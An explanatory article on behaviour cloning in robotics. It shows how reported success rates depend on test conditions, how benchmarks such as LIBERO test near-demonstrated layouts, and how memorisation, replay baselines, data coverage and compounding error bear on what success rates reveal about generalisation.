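# Success rates in behaviour cloning and what they leave out about generalisation

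## Behaviour cloning and what a success rate measures

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act by copying an expert. In robotics, the expert performs a task many times while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the actions the expert made it take. A learning algorithm then fits a program to the recordings, so that it outputs roughly the action the expert took when the sensor readings were similar. Michael Bain and Claude Sammut set out a framework for the method in 1995, and it is now one of the standard ways to train robot arms to pick up, place and open things. Researchers nearly always report the result as a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task.

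### From demonstrations to a policy

Training produces a *policy*, a program that takes the current observation and returns an action. For a robot arm, the observation is usually one or more camera images plus readings from the arm's joints and gripper, and sometimes a written instruction. The action is a command for a small movement. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark described below, the action is seven numbers, six for the change in the hand's position and orientation and one for the gripper.

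A *demonstration* is one recorded expert execution of the task, a sequence of observations and actions (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …). Experts often produce demonstrations by teleoperation, which means steering the robot remotely. Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation*, used a SpaceMouse, a desktop joystick with six axes, and notes that the demonstrator typically ends a recording once the task is complete. A dataset made this way consists of successes, and it shows how to recover from a mistake only where the expert made one along the way.

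Training is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind that fits an image classifier to labelled photographs, with the expert's action as the label. Write D for the recorded pairs of observation and action, π for the policy and L for a loss, a number that grows as the policy's output departs from the expert's. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

average over (o, a) in D of L(π(o), a).

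A common choice of L is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the policy gives the expert's actual action a low probability. Zhu calls this objective a surrogate. The optimiser increases agreement with the expert on recorded observations, but people care about the expected success rate. The loss doesn't measure whether the cup ended up on the shelf, so somebody has to run the policy to find out.

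### Rollouts and action chunks

A *rollout* is one trial in which the policy runs by itself. Each observation in a rollout depends on what the policy just did, rather than on what the expert did, as in a demonstration. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes physical interaction as a closed loop because actions change the environment, and with it the observations available for the next decision. If a reach lands a centimetre off, the next image may be unlike anything in the demonstrations, and over a long task such errors can compound.

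Most current policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, from a single observation. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) writes the chunk predicted at time t as a_t, a_{t+1}, up to a_{t+H−1}, where H is the chunk length, and cites models with lengths of 4 and 50. The robot need not execute the whole chunk. The number of actions it executes between observations is the *execution horizon*. In *MiniWAM* (2026), for instance, the policy predicts 16 actions, and the robot executes the first ten before the policy predicts again from a new observation. LIBERO runs at 20 actions per second, so with an execution horizon of 50 the robot moves for two and a half seconds without a new observation.

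ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy are two policy types that recur in the literature on evaluation. ACT uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict actions in chunks. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action sequence remains. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) groups both with models that map images and robot readings to actions without needing an instruction.

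Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also take an instruction as input, and usually build on a network already trained on other data to relate images to text. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA trained on large datasets from many kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence's π0 produces continuous actions by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, as *DSSP* (2026) describes. Its successor is π0.5. VLAs and diffusion policies overlap. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) uses 7,000 hours of robot data to compare designs. It studies a diffusion policy with lightweight vision and language encoders alongside a VLA that also generates actions by diffusion, both with 30-step action chunks.

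### The success rate as a weighted average

A success rate is based on a yes/no test of each rollout. In a simulator, a short program checks the positions of objects, for example whether the bowl is in the drawer. There is always a time limit too. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's score on a task as the probability that the test is true at any step up to step H, where H is the length of the trial, not of a chunk, so a rollout that would have succeeded one second later counts as a failure.

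Let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, write the success rate as

S(m, c) = E[Y | m, c],

the expected value of Y for model m under conditions c. Their conditions include the starting positions of the objects, the instruction the model receives and the execution horizon. The horizon alone can matter a good deal. On the same 500 starting states, with the same weights, π0.5 succeeded 83.2% of the time when it executed fifty actions per observation and 99.4% of the time when it executed ten.

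A real test covers many conditions, and the reported figure averages over them:

J = Σ w_c p_c, where the weights w_c add up to 1.

Here p_c is the probability that the policy succeeds under condition c, and w_c is the share of the test that condition c receives. The p_c depend on the policy and its settings, while the evaluator sets the w_c, deliberately or not. The number of successes divided by the number of rollouts estimates J for those weights.

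Zhu lists four ways a single task can vary: the background, the camera viewpoint, the particular object (a red mug instead of a blue one) and the spatial layout. Nobody tests every combination. A condition left out of the test has a weight of zero, so the policy's behaviour there has no effect on J.

In a made-up test with 100 placements of an object, 90 are near a placement in the demonstrations and 10 are far from all of them. Policy A has more or less learned to repeat the demonstrated motions. Policy B is a little clumsier but finds the object.

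| | Near a demonstrated placement | Far from any | Score, 90/10 mix | Score, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | 0% | 85.5% | 47.5% |
| Policy B | 86% | 82% | 85.6% | 84.0% |

On the 90/10 test, A scores 0.9 × 95 = 85.5% and B scores 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 82 = 85.6%, effectively a tie. On a test with half of the placements near and half far, the same policies score 47.5% and 84%.

The tie depends on the mix of placements in the test. If w is the weight on near placements, A's lead over B is 0.95w − [0.86w + 0.82(1 − w)] = 0.91w − 0.82. The lead is zero at w ≈ 0.901, which happens to be almost exactly the weight in the 90/10 test. With only near placements, A would lead by nine points.

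The right weights depend on where the robot will work. If a fixture on a production line presents each part in the same spot, A is the better policy and its zero does not matter. In a home kitchen, A would be useless. The evaluator can always report the two left-hand columns of the table, which let a reader calculate J for any mix.

The "far" column is also the one that measures generalisation. Zhu defines a cloned policy's generalisation as its expected success over the starting states in the task that the demonstrations did not cover. By that measure, A scores 0% and B scores 82%.

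When the far placements have zero weight, even a large number of rollouts may not separate A from B unless the test changes. Ide and colleagues prove this with a toy system whose state is a single number x. At each step x becomes 1.1x + a, where a is the policy's action, and the trial fails if x reaches 1 or −1. One policy always uses a = −0.6x. The other does the same while x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and does nothing otherwise. If both start from the same point inside that range, x halves at every step under either policy. Their trajectories are identical, so no number of rollouts from that range can distinguish them, by success rate or any other measurement of the trajectories. If the starting points are instead drawn evenly from −0.95 to 0.95, the first policy never fails. The second lets x drift outwards whenever it starts outside the narrower range, and succeeds in only 1/1.9, or about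 53%, of trials.

Real models can show a similar pattern to the toy example. X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded on about 98% of LIBERO-Object's standard starting states, but their success rates differed by 67 percentage points when Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm.

### LIBERO, and what its standard test covers

So many of the results in this field come from LIBERO that its construction is worth knowing in some detail. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study lifelong learning: whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can reuse what it knows and avoid forgetting it. It has 130 simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks for a robot arm, in these suites:

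| Suite | Tasks | What changes from task to task |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate, told apart by location |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which object to pick up and place |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | The goal, with the same objects in the same layout |
| LIBERO-90 | 90 | A mixture, in short tasks |
| LIBERO-Long (or LIBERO-10) | 10 | A mixture, in longer tasks |

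Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, recorded by teleoperation. The success test is a list of conditions that must all be true at once. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside it.

Liu and colleagues ran 20 rollouts per task, each up to 600 steps long. Most researchers now use 50 stored starting states per task, with one rollout from each, across the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites. That makes 500 rollouts per suite and 2,000 in all. In the formula above, each task therefore has a weight of 1/40 and each starting state a weight of 1/2,000. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026) gives the calculation and states that, because the suites are the same size, the mean of the four suite scores equals the pooled rate.

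Success rates are now close to 100%. The policy in *E0.5* (2026) succeeded in 1,978 of the 2,000 rollouts, or 98.9%. This average hides some variation between tasks, since the policy succeeded in only 45 of 50 attempts to place a wine bottle on a cabinet.

The "standard protocol" also varies between sources. The *LIBERO* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used robot-learning software recommends 10 rollouts per task, 400 in total, averaged over three random seeds. On the Spatial and Object suites, Ide and colleagues stop a rollout after 280 steps, while *MiniWAM* allows 400, plus 30 at the start for the scene to settle. A policy that needs 350 steps to finish a task would fail under the first limit but succeed under the second. Two LIBERO scores a point apart may not be comparable unless both papers report these settings.

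A bigger limitation is that the 2,000 rollouts test the policy on the tasks it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues use their formal definition to show that the instruction, visual surroundings, set of objects and success test are the same in training and testing. The only difference is a small change in the starting layout. This design is reasonable for its original purpose, because a study of forgetting has to return to old tasks, but it is a weak test of generalisation.

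Ide and colleagues measured the difference in layout for LIBERO-Object. In six of the ten tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 stored starting states. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. Every starting position is within 4.8 mm of one from which a demonstration began, and within 0.7 mm in the six tasks with a stationary target. The benchmark's task files allow a region of 5 cm by 5 cm for the target, but the stored states span at most 39% of its width. In the made-up example, all of these states would fall in the "near" column.

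*HINT-WAM* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Its policy, trained on LIBERO-90, succeeded on 78.88% of rollouts from the fixed test placements and on 80.94% of 1,800 rollouts from random placements that never coincided with them. A policy that had memorised the test placements should have done worse on the random ones. This is fair evidence that the exact test states had not leaked into training. It is weaker evidence that the test as a whole is far from the demonstrations, because a random placement can avoid every test placement and still be a few millimetres from a demonstrated one. *HINT-WAM* concludes only that the test measures generalisation to new starting layouts of the training tasks, not to new tasks.

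### What "robust understanding" could mean in a test

Researchers often want to conclude from a high test score that the policy understands the task, or understands it robustly. "Understanding" is a vague term, but it can be defined in a way that an evaluator can check. In this sense, a policy robustly understands a task if it keeps succeeding when the scene or wording changes but the task stays the same, and if its behaviour changes appropriately when the task changes.

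Valle and colleagues turned a similar idea into automatic tests, using a method from software testing that compares pairs of runs without needing to know the correct output of either. They run a policy, change the input, run it again and measure the distance between the two paths of the robot's hand. Replacing "pick" with "grab", adding an object well away from the target or adjusting the brightness should keep the path within a tolerance δ of the original. Changing "pick the apple" to "don't pick the apple" should change the path by at least δ. Moving the apple by a displacement Δp should change the path roughly in proportion, by between α‖Δp‖ and β‖Δp‖, with α and β set in advance.

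When the apple is moved, the task stays the same, so the policy should still succeed, but its motion has to change. Comparing paths can also be too strict, since a policy may reach around a new object from the other side and still do the job well. Continued success is therefore the better criterion for changes that preserve the task, and the path is useful mainly for showing how the policy succeeded.

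Both parts of the definition are necessary. A robot that replays one recorded motion with its cameras switched off would pass every test in which the path ought to stay the same, but it would also make that motion when told not to. Another policy may respond to every change of instruction and still fail after a change that should not affect its behaviour.

Ide and colleagues found a case of this on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, so the image alone doesn't identify the task. They gave each model the instruction for a different task from the one the episode was set up for. SmolVLA, a small open VLA, completed the instructed task 82.8% of the time and never completed the original one, which suggests that it uses the instruction. But adding two neutral words to the end of the correct instruction cut its success from 77.6% to 16.0%.

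X-VLA scored 98.8% on both of those language tests but dropped to 22.1% when the target object was moved a few centimetres. A claim of understanding therefore has to specify which changes it covers, because a policy that handles changes in wording may not handle changes in position.

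## How to tell whether a policy is recalling its demonstrations

A policy that fails when the target object moves a few centimetres may have learned little more than to repeat the demonstrated motions. Evaluators cannot tell this from the success rate, but they often can by comparing the policy with its training data. They can measure how closely its motions match the recorded ones, and they can replay the recordings on the robot without the policy and count how often this completes the task.

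### The cup-grasping test

Researchers typically train Diffusion Policy on 50 to 200 demonstrations, although the network has over 100 million parameters. They keep training until it fits the recorded actions closely, even if its error on held-out recordings has begun to rise. The resulting policies do well on real robots, even though elsewhere in machine learning this pattern is a sign of overfitting and predicts poor results on new inputs.

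He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, proposed that a diffusion policy works as a lookup table, matching the current image to the most similar training image and outputting the action sequence recorded there almost unchanged. Overfitting would then be useful, because it makes the stored sequences accurate. When they stopped training at the lowest held-out error, the policy could not even reproduce the demonstrated trajectories.

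Their main test used a robot arm that grasps a cup. They recorded 30 demonstrations with the cup at evenly spaced positions, leaving an empty square in the middle of the workspace. Each position had exactly one demonstration, so the data never contained two ways to reach the same cup. A fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist supplied the images. After checking that the policy worked at all 30 positions, they changed the scene in four ways:

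| Change | What a policy that adapts would do | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Cup between demonstrated positions | Blend the neighbouring motions | Followed one of the neighbouring motions |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Blend, with worse results in the middle | Followed a demonstrated motion |
| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Get steadily worse | Followed a demonstrated motion |
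| Extra objects, new lighting, or a picture of a cat or dog in place of the fixed camera's image | Get worse, and move erratically for the cat and dog | Followed a demonstrated motion, mostly the same one or two |

Tests with the cup between demonstrated positions provide the best evidence, because the ideal motion there differs from every recorded one. The cat and dog pictures are more striking but harder to interpret, because a network trained on only 30 reaches might output something close to one of those reaches for any meaningless input, even if it interpolated sensibly between real cup positions.

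### The similarity score

He and colleagues measured copying with a similarity score:

S = 1 − s(r, 1) / s(1, 2).

Here r is the trajectory the policy produced, 1 is the closest training trajectory and 2 is the second closest. The function s is the average distance between matched points on two trajectories.

Suppose the policy's path runs 0.4 cm from the nearest training path, and the two nearest training paths are 4 cm apart. Then S = 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. A path halfway between the two would be 2 cm from each and score 0.5, while an exact copy would score 1. S is negative if the policy's path is farther from the nearest training path than the two training paths are from each other. In the cup test, S was close to 1 with and without distractors.

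S measures copying, not quality. A policy can copy the wrong demonstration perfectly and score near 1 while the robot closes its gripper on empty air. In two of seven distractor scenes, He and colleagues found that the policy's output matched the wrong recording even though the cup was still at a demonstrated position.

The score also depends on where the evaluator puts the cup. If the cup is a tenth of the way from one demonstrated position to the next, a policy that interpolates perfectly will also score about 0.9. The test is most informative near the midpoint, where copying gives a score near 1 and interpolation gives about 0.5.

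Dense demonstrations lower the score for a different reason. If the two nearest training paths are 0.8 cm apart, the same 0.4 cm deviation gives S = 0.5, although the robot's motion is just as close to a recording as before. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluator also reports the two distances.

### Why a large model memorises a small dataset

Diffusion training adds random noise to recorded actions and teaches the network to recover the clean action from the noisy one. For a finite dataset, this training problem has an exact solution, which Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, used to build a policy without training a network. Leaving out a scaling factor, the best guess at the clean action, given a noisy action x, is a weighted average of the recorded actions a_i:

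best guess = Σ w_i a_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is the amount of noise and the weights add up to 1.

If the recorded actions are 0 and 10 and the noisy value is 4, then with σ = 10 the actions get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, and the best guess is a blend of the two, 4.75. With σ = 1, the action at 0 gets more than 99.99% of the weight and the best guess is almost exactly 0. As the model removes the noise, σ shrinks towards zero and the result settles on a single recorded action, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly could only repeat its training data.

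Real networks produce new outputs because they miss this optimum, underfitting and tending to smooth between examples. A very large network trained on few examples is less likely to do either. He and colleagues illustrated this by training diffusion models to generate points on a star-shaped outline. A model with about 9.5 million parameters and 20 training points output little besides those 20 points. With 100,000 training points, a model of that size reproduced the whole outline.

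Memorisation could be partial in these experiments. The large model trained on a few points from an ellipse interpolated where the points were close together and failed across the wider gaps. This suggests that one policy could recall its demonstrations in one part of the workspace and interpolate between them in another.

The closed-form policy has an adjustable bandwidth, h, that controls how much it interpolates between demonstrations. The bandwidth appears in a second term added to the exponent, −‖z − z_i‖² / 2h², where z describes the current observation and z_i a recorded one. The smaller h is, the more similar a recorded observation must be to the current one for its action to count. If the demonstrated cups are at 0 and 10 cm and the new cup is at 4 cm, only the nearer demonstration matters with h = 1 cm, while both matter with h = 10 cm.

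With a large h alone, the policy picks between the two recorded reaches roughly at random. To blend them, it needs a second setting, τ, which smooths over actions. If τ is small, the policy copies a recorded reach, and if τ is too large, it averages motions that it should keep separate.

Smoothing made a large difference in simulated tasks where the policy receives object positions instead of images. On a nut-fitting task called Square, the closed-form policy succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 14% for a policy that copied the nearest recorded action and 89% for a trained diffusion policy. On a can-moving task, it succeeded only 29% of the time, while the trained policy reached 100%. Mishra and Manchester suspect this is because the can starts from a much wider range of positions. If so, weighted recall did better where the demonstrations were denser relative to the test.

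### Explicit lookup tables as a baseline

If a policy behaves like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should match its score. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT), which encodes the current observation with a small trained network, finds the most similar stored frame, and executes the actions recorded after it.

At the 30 demonstrated cup positions, ALT and Diffusion Policy both succeeded in every trial. ALT took about 0.009 seconds per prediction and used 45.5 MB of memory, while Diffusion Policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 GB. A simpler table that compared raw pixels found the right recording every time but completed only 63.3% of the real grasps. ALT can flag an image as unfamiliar when even the best match is poor, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. Without the arm's pose as an input, a strict threshold flagged all seven distractor scenes and a looser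 one flagged two.

Equal scores show that a lookup table is enough to pass this test, but Diffusion Policy may still compute its actions differently.

A much larger comparison, *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026), found similar results on LIBERO. The researchers stored about 137,000 frames from its demonstrations. At each step, their program finds the 13 stored frames most similar to the current one, each from a different demonstration, and executes a weighted average of the actions that followed them. Without any policy training, the program succeeded in 91.7% of the 2,000 standard rollouts, compared with 82.2% for SmolVLA, 90.6% for π0-FAST (a variant of π0) and 97.7% for π0.5.

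The table did best on LIBERO-Object, at 99.8%, where the starting positions almost coincide with demonstrated ones and a policy needs little beyond recall. On the longer tasks of LIBERO-Long it fell to 81.4%, against 96.2% for π0.5, which is decent evidence that π0.5 does something on long tasks that averaging nearby frames does not. The table's overall score dropped to 77.4% with a tenth of the demonstrations, and to 78.6% when the program copied only the nearest frame instead of averaging nearby ones.

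A small drop in success rate when conditions change does not rule out recall. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera angle, lighting, layout, wording and other features of the same tasks, a lookup table scored 82.4%. It lost 9.3 points, the smallest drop of any policy in the comparison. X-VLA lost 30 points. π0.5 lost 12 but still scored slightly higher than the table, at 85.5%. With only 420 altered scenes, that three-point gap is too small to tell which is better.

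Grachev and colleagues also compared the actions of eight VLAs with the training data. All eight models' action chunks were closer to a training chunk from the same task than chunks from held-out human demonstrations were. Recall could explain this, but human demonstrations also vary in small, idiosyncratic ways, so a policy that has learned the typical motion will be nearer the middle of the data than a new human recording is. The similarity score at a midpoint placement is a better test, because recall and good interpolation would produce different motions there.

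### Open-loop replay

The simplest baseline replays a recorded action sequence without using any observations after the start, and the evaluator counts successes. Replaying from the recording's own starting state shows how much the task depends on feedback when nothing has moved. Replaying from the test's starting states shows whether the test varies enough to make a fixed motion fail.

In *DexArena*, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) replayed all 4,112 successful demonstrations they had accepted, each from its recorded starting state. The demonstrations covered 30 short simulated tasks for robot hands. The replay succeeded in 3,222 cases, or 78%.

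| Type of task | Replay success | Lowest task in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing | 98% | Opening a fridge, 93% |
| Twisting and screwing | 87% | Unscrewing a cap, 73% |
| Grasping and placement | 84% | Picking up a bolt or debris, 74% |
| Pressing | 83% | Dispensing liquid from a pipette, 39% |
| Scooping and pouring | 74% | Scooping a tomato, 38% |
| Insertion and assembly | 65% | Putting a lid on a blender, 58% |

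Some replays fail because the simulator can restore the position of every object but not the exact state of the contacts between them, so each replay begins slightly differently. The difference can grow while the hand touches things, and the replay does not correct it as a human operator would. Replay success tended to be lower on tasks in which the hand spent more of its time touching the object (a rank correlation of −0.58).

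On plug insertion, replaying the recordings succeeded 62% of the time and the best of six learned policies 16%, but only the learned policies started from randomised positions. A fair comparison would replay the recordings from those positions too.

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a real two-armed robot in *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. They returned the objects to their positions in a demonstration, replacing the cucumbers and celery with similar ones, and replayed the recorded actions. The table compares the results with those of one of their own policies, which was trained by imitation and predicts motion and touch together. They ran 20 rollouts per task and scored the celery task cut by cut.

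| Task | Replay | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping a fried egg | 100% | 95% |
| Cutting celery | 46% | 50% |
| Wiping a plate | 50% | 100% |
| Peeling a cucumber | 40% | 75% |

The policy ran under the ordinary test procedure, so Zheng and colleagues present the comparison as supplementary. It is still useful for choosing tasks. A 95% score on egg flipping is weak evidence that a policy responds to what it sees or feels, since a fixed motion can flip the egg when it is in the right place. Wiping and peeling are better tests, probably because the tool has to stay in contact with a surface.

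### Retrieve, align and replay

Replay works much better if the robot first adjusts the recorded motion to fit the scene. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, built a system called MT3 that does this. It uses the instruction to select demonstrations of the right skill, then picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and pose to the new object. A pose estimator estimates the new object's pose relative to the recorded one. The robot then moves its hand to the matching starting pose and replays the recorded hand motion without further feedback.

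The experimenters taught MT3 to do 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours. MT3 succeeded in 78.25% of rollouts on those tasks and in 68% on 100 further tasks with unfamiliar objects. For these rollouts, the experimenters placed the objects at random, rotated them by up to 45 degrees and added between 5 and 20 distractors.

MT3 succeeded more than 80% of the time on tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping, stirring, placing and grasping. It had trouble with plugs and small keys, which need millimetre precision, because a small alignment error persists through the whole replay. Deformable objects such as fabric were difficult because they respond differently each time. MT3 could also fail to detect a kettle's spout and approach the kettle the wrong way round. When the right motion lay between two demonstrated ones, it still replayed one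 of them.

This result complicates any test based on moving an object. MT3 uses a pose estimator to adapt to new placements, but it always copies the interaction from a demonstration. Its path could therefore look new in the robot's coordinates and exactly match a recording in the object's coordinates. An evaluator who suspects this can compute S in both.

### When recall is enough

He and colleagues argue that memorisation, as described in the lookup-table account, is beneficial when data are scarce. A policy that recalls its actions still takes a new observation before each chunk. If the cup slides to the left halfway through a reach, the next image resembles a different part of the data, and the policy recalls the next chunk from there. The full motion can join pieces of several demonstrations without matching any of them from start to finish, so it is better to compute S on chunks as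 well as on whole trajectories.

A policy can succeed by recalling the nearest demonstration if the demonstrations are close enough together for the error the task tolerates. Suppose a gripper can be up to 2 cm off and still grasp a cup, and the cup may stand anywhere in a 40 cm square. On a square grid, the point farthest from any demonstration is about 0.71 grid spacings away, so the spacing can be at most 2.8 cm. That takes 15 × 15 = 225 demonstrations. With a tolerance of 5 mm it takes 57 × 57 = 3,249, and if the object can also turn, each position needs demonstrations at several angles. Recall is practical for grasping a cup in a small area, but it soon becomes impractical for tasks that need more precision over a larger area, such as inserting a plug in a kitchen.

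Learned policies may do more than recall as their data grow, though the evidence is indirect. He and colleagues tested only small datasets and leave the question open for larger ones. Dreczkowski and colleagues trained a single behaviour-cloning policy alongside their retrieval systems. With few demonstrations per task, it memorised them and did poorly. It benefited from variety, though, performing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. A pure lookup table probably would not share information between tasks in this way. They predict that such a policy will eventually overtake retrieval, but it had not done so at 50 demonstrations per task, the most they tried.

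In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) challenge one part of the lookup account, the idea that the random noise a diffusion or flow policy starts from slightly changes which stored sequence comes out. They examined flow policies in states where several actions are equally good, such as when a robot can push a T-shaped block from either side. The sampled actions formed a single cluster. Replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered success by only two to four points on three tasks, whereas an average of several distinct recorded motions should often fail. A table that always returns the same entry would produce both results, so they count against random selection among stored motions but don't rule out deterministic recall.

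Pan and colleagues also propose measuring a different quantity, *manifold adherence*, which is how plausible an action is for an unfamiliar observation, regardless of its distance from the nearest recorded action. A reach that ends midway between two demonstrated cups has S = 0.5 and may be entirely plausible. They attribute the advantage of flow policies on high-precision tasks to manifold adherence, which they trace to training the network to refine its output in steps with noise added.

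### What the measurements allow an evaluator to conclude

A high S at a placement midway between well-separated demonstrations is good evidence of recall. If the rollout also succeeds, the nearest recorded motion was close enough to work, and success will probably fall as the distance from the demonstrations grows. If it fails, adding demonstrations near that placement is a sensible remedy. A high S at a demonstrated placement isn't evidence either way, because a policy that had learned the task perfectly would also move much as the expert did.

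A low S means that the policy did not copy the nearest trajectory closely, relative to the spacing of the data. The policy could be interpolating or moving erratically, and only the outcome of the rollout can distinguish the two. A score near 0.5 with a successful grasp at the midpoint between two demonstrated positions supports the claim that the policy interpolates between them, but not that it generalises to placements outside the demonstrated area.

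If replaying a demonstration often succeeds from the test's starting states, the test is too easy to show adaptation. A learned policy may still be using its cameras, but its score on that test is not evidence that it is. High replay success from the recorded starting state shows only that the task needs little correction when nothing has moved.

If replaying a demonstration rarely succeeds from the test's starting states, a fixed motion is not enough, so a policy that succeeds there must be using its observations somehow. It may still be recalling demonstrations a chunk at a time or aligning a recording to the object, so the natural next check is a retrieval baseline on the same starting states. If replay fails even from the recorded starting state, contact alone may explain the low score, and the evaluator cannot attribute it to variety in the test.

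## How to measure what the demonstrations cover

A policy can succeed by recall when some demonstration is close enough to each situation it meets. To predict where it will fail, an evaluator therefore needs to know which situations the demonstrations cover. The number of recordings is a poor substitute, because two hundred recordings of a cup in one spot cover only that spot.

Coverage has three parts, and a dataset can have one without the others. *Breadth* is the range of conditions in the demonstrations, such as objects, rooms and lighting. *Density* is how close the nearest demonstration is to a given test condition. *Recovery coverage* is whether the demonstrations include the states a policy reaches after its own mistakes. If an expert grasps a cup 200 times all over one kitchen table, the data are dense in cup positions on that table. But they cover only one kitchen, and unless the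 expert fumbled, they include no examples of handling a tipped cup.

### How much a random set of demonstrations misses

Suppose the cup can stand in ten equally likely places, and the demonstrator picks one at random each time. A single demonstration misses a given place with probability 0.9, so 12 demonstrations all miss it with probability 0.9¹² = 0.28. On average, 12 demonstrations leave 28% of the places uncovered, and 25 leave 7%. Statisticians call this quantity the *missing mass*, the probability that the next draw is something the sample doesn't contain.

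Random demonstrations miss a larger share of conditions when several factors vary at once. Ten placements and five kinds of lighting make 50 combinations, and 50 random demonstrations leave on average 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% of them unseen. It takes 149 random demonstrations to get below 5%. A demonstrator who worked down a list would cover all 50 combinations with 50 recordings.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the missing mass to bound the error of behaviour cloning in problems with a finite set of states. Their policy is a lookup table that copies the expert exactly in every state that appears in the data and may do anything elsewhere. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the policy makes errors only in states that are missing from the data.

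The argument takes three steps:

- The expert reaches a particular state with probability p, and N demonstrations all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N.
- That state therefore adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected error rate. The product is never more than about 0.37/N, because common states are almost certainly in the data and rare ones hardly matter.
- Adding up all the states gives an expected error rate of at most 0.37 |S| / N.

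Rajaraman and colleagues state the result as |S|/N, up to a constant. For 50 combinations and 50 demonstrations the formula gives 37%, just above the exact figure of 36%.

Camera images never repeat exactly, so if coverage required an exact match, the demonstrations would cover no real test state. An evaluator can still measure coverage by dividing the workspace into cells about as large as the error the task tolerates and checking which cells contain a demonstration. The cup-grasping example in the previous section needed 225 demonstrations, one in each cell of a grid. If the demonstrator chose 225 positions at random instead, about 37% of the cells would stay empty.

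A different guarantee applies to breadth. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, cloned demonstrations to get a range of candidate policies, then adjusted the mix of policies by running them in N further simulated environments, for example with differently shaped mugs. With probability 1 − δ, the average cost in new environments is at most

average cost in the N environments + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N],

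where cost runs from 0 to 1 and KL measures how far the adjustment moved the mix away from the cloned one. If KL is 10 and δ is 0.01, the second term is 0.14 for 500 environments and 0.07 for 2,000. N counts environments, so more attempts on the same mugs do not shrink it. The guarantee also covers only new environments from the same distribution. A bound computed on mugs has no bearing on teapots.

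### How a policy leaves the demonstrated states

The missing mass concerns states that the expert visits, but a running policy also reaches states that the expert never did. The classic analysis of this problem, *compounding error*, is by Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose the task lasts H steps, and at each step on the expert's path the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the policy never gets back on track and loses all the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so

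expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ H²ε, summing over t from 1 to H.

With ε = 0.001, the policy loses an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Combining this quadratic growth with the missing mass gives Rajaraman and colleagues' bound, |S|H²/N.

A cost that accumulates at every step can grow with the square of the episode length. A success rate counts each episode only as a pass or a fail. If one mistake is fatal, the policy in this example fails 9.5% of the time over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200, so its failure rate is roughly proportional to episode length.

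Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects demonstrations in the states that the policy itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
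4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat.

In a kart-racing game where the kart could fall off the track, training on more laps of the expert's own driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the data contained no example of standing right up against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. More expert play did not fix this, but DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck. The policies in both games were linear and far smaller than today's, but the gap was in the data, so a larger network would have had it too.

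The guarantee for DAgger replaces H²ε with uHε, where ε is now the error on the states the policy itself visits and u is the extra loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. When a mistake is easy to undo, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to H. When a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as H and the advantage disappears. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case asking the expert for help doesn't improve on plain cloning. In a state that never came up during training, the learner has no record of the expert's action or of what its own actions would do.

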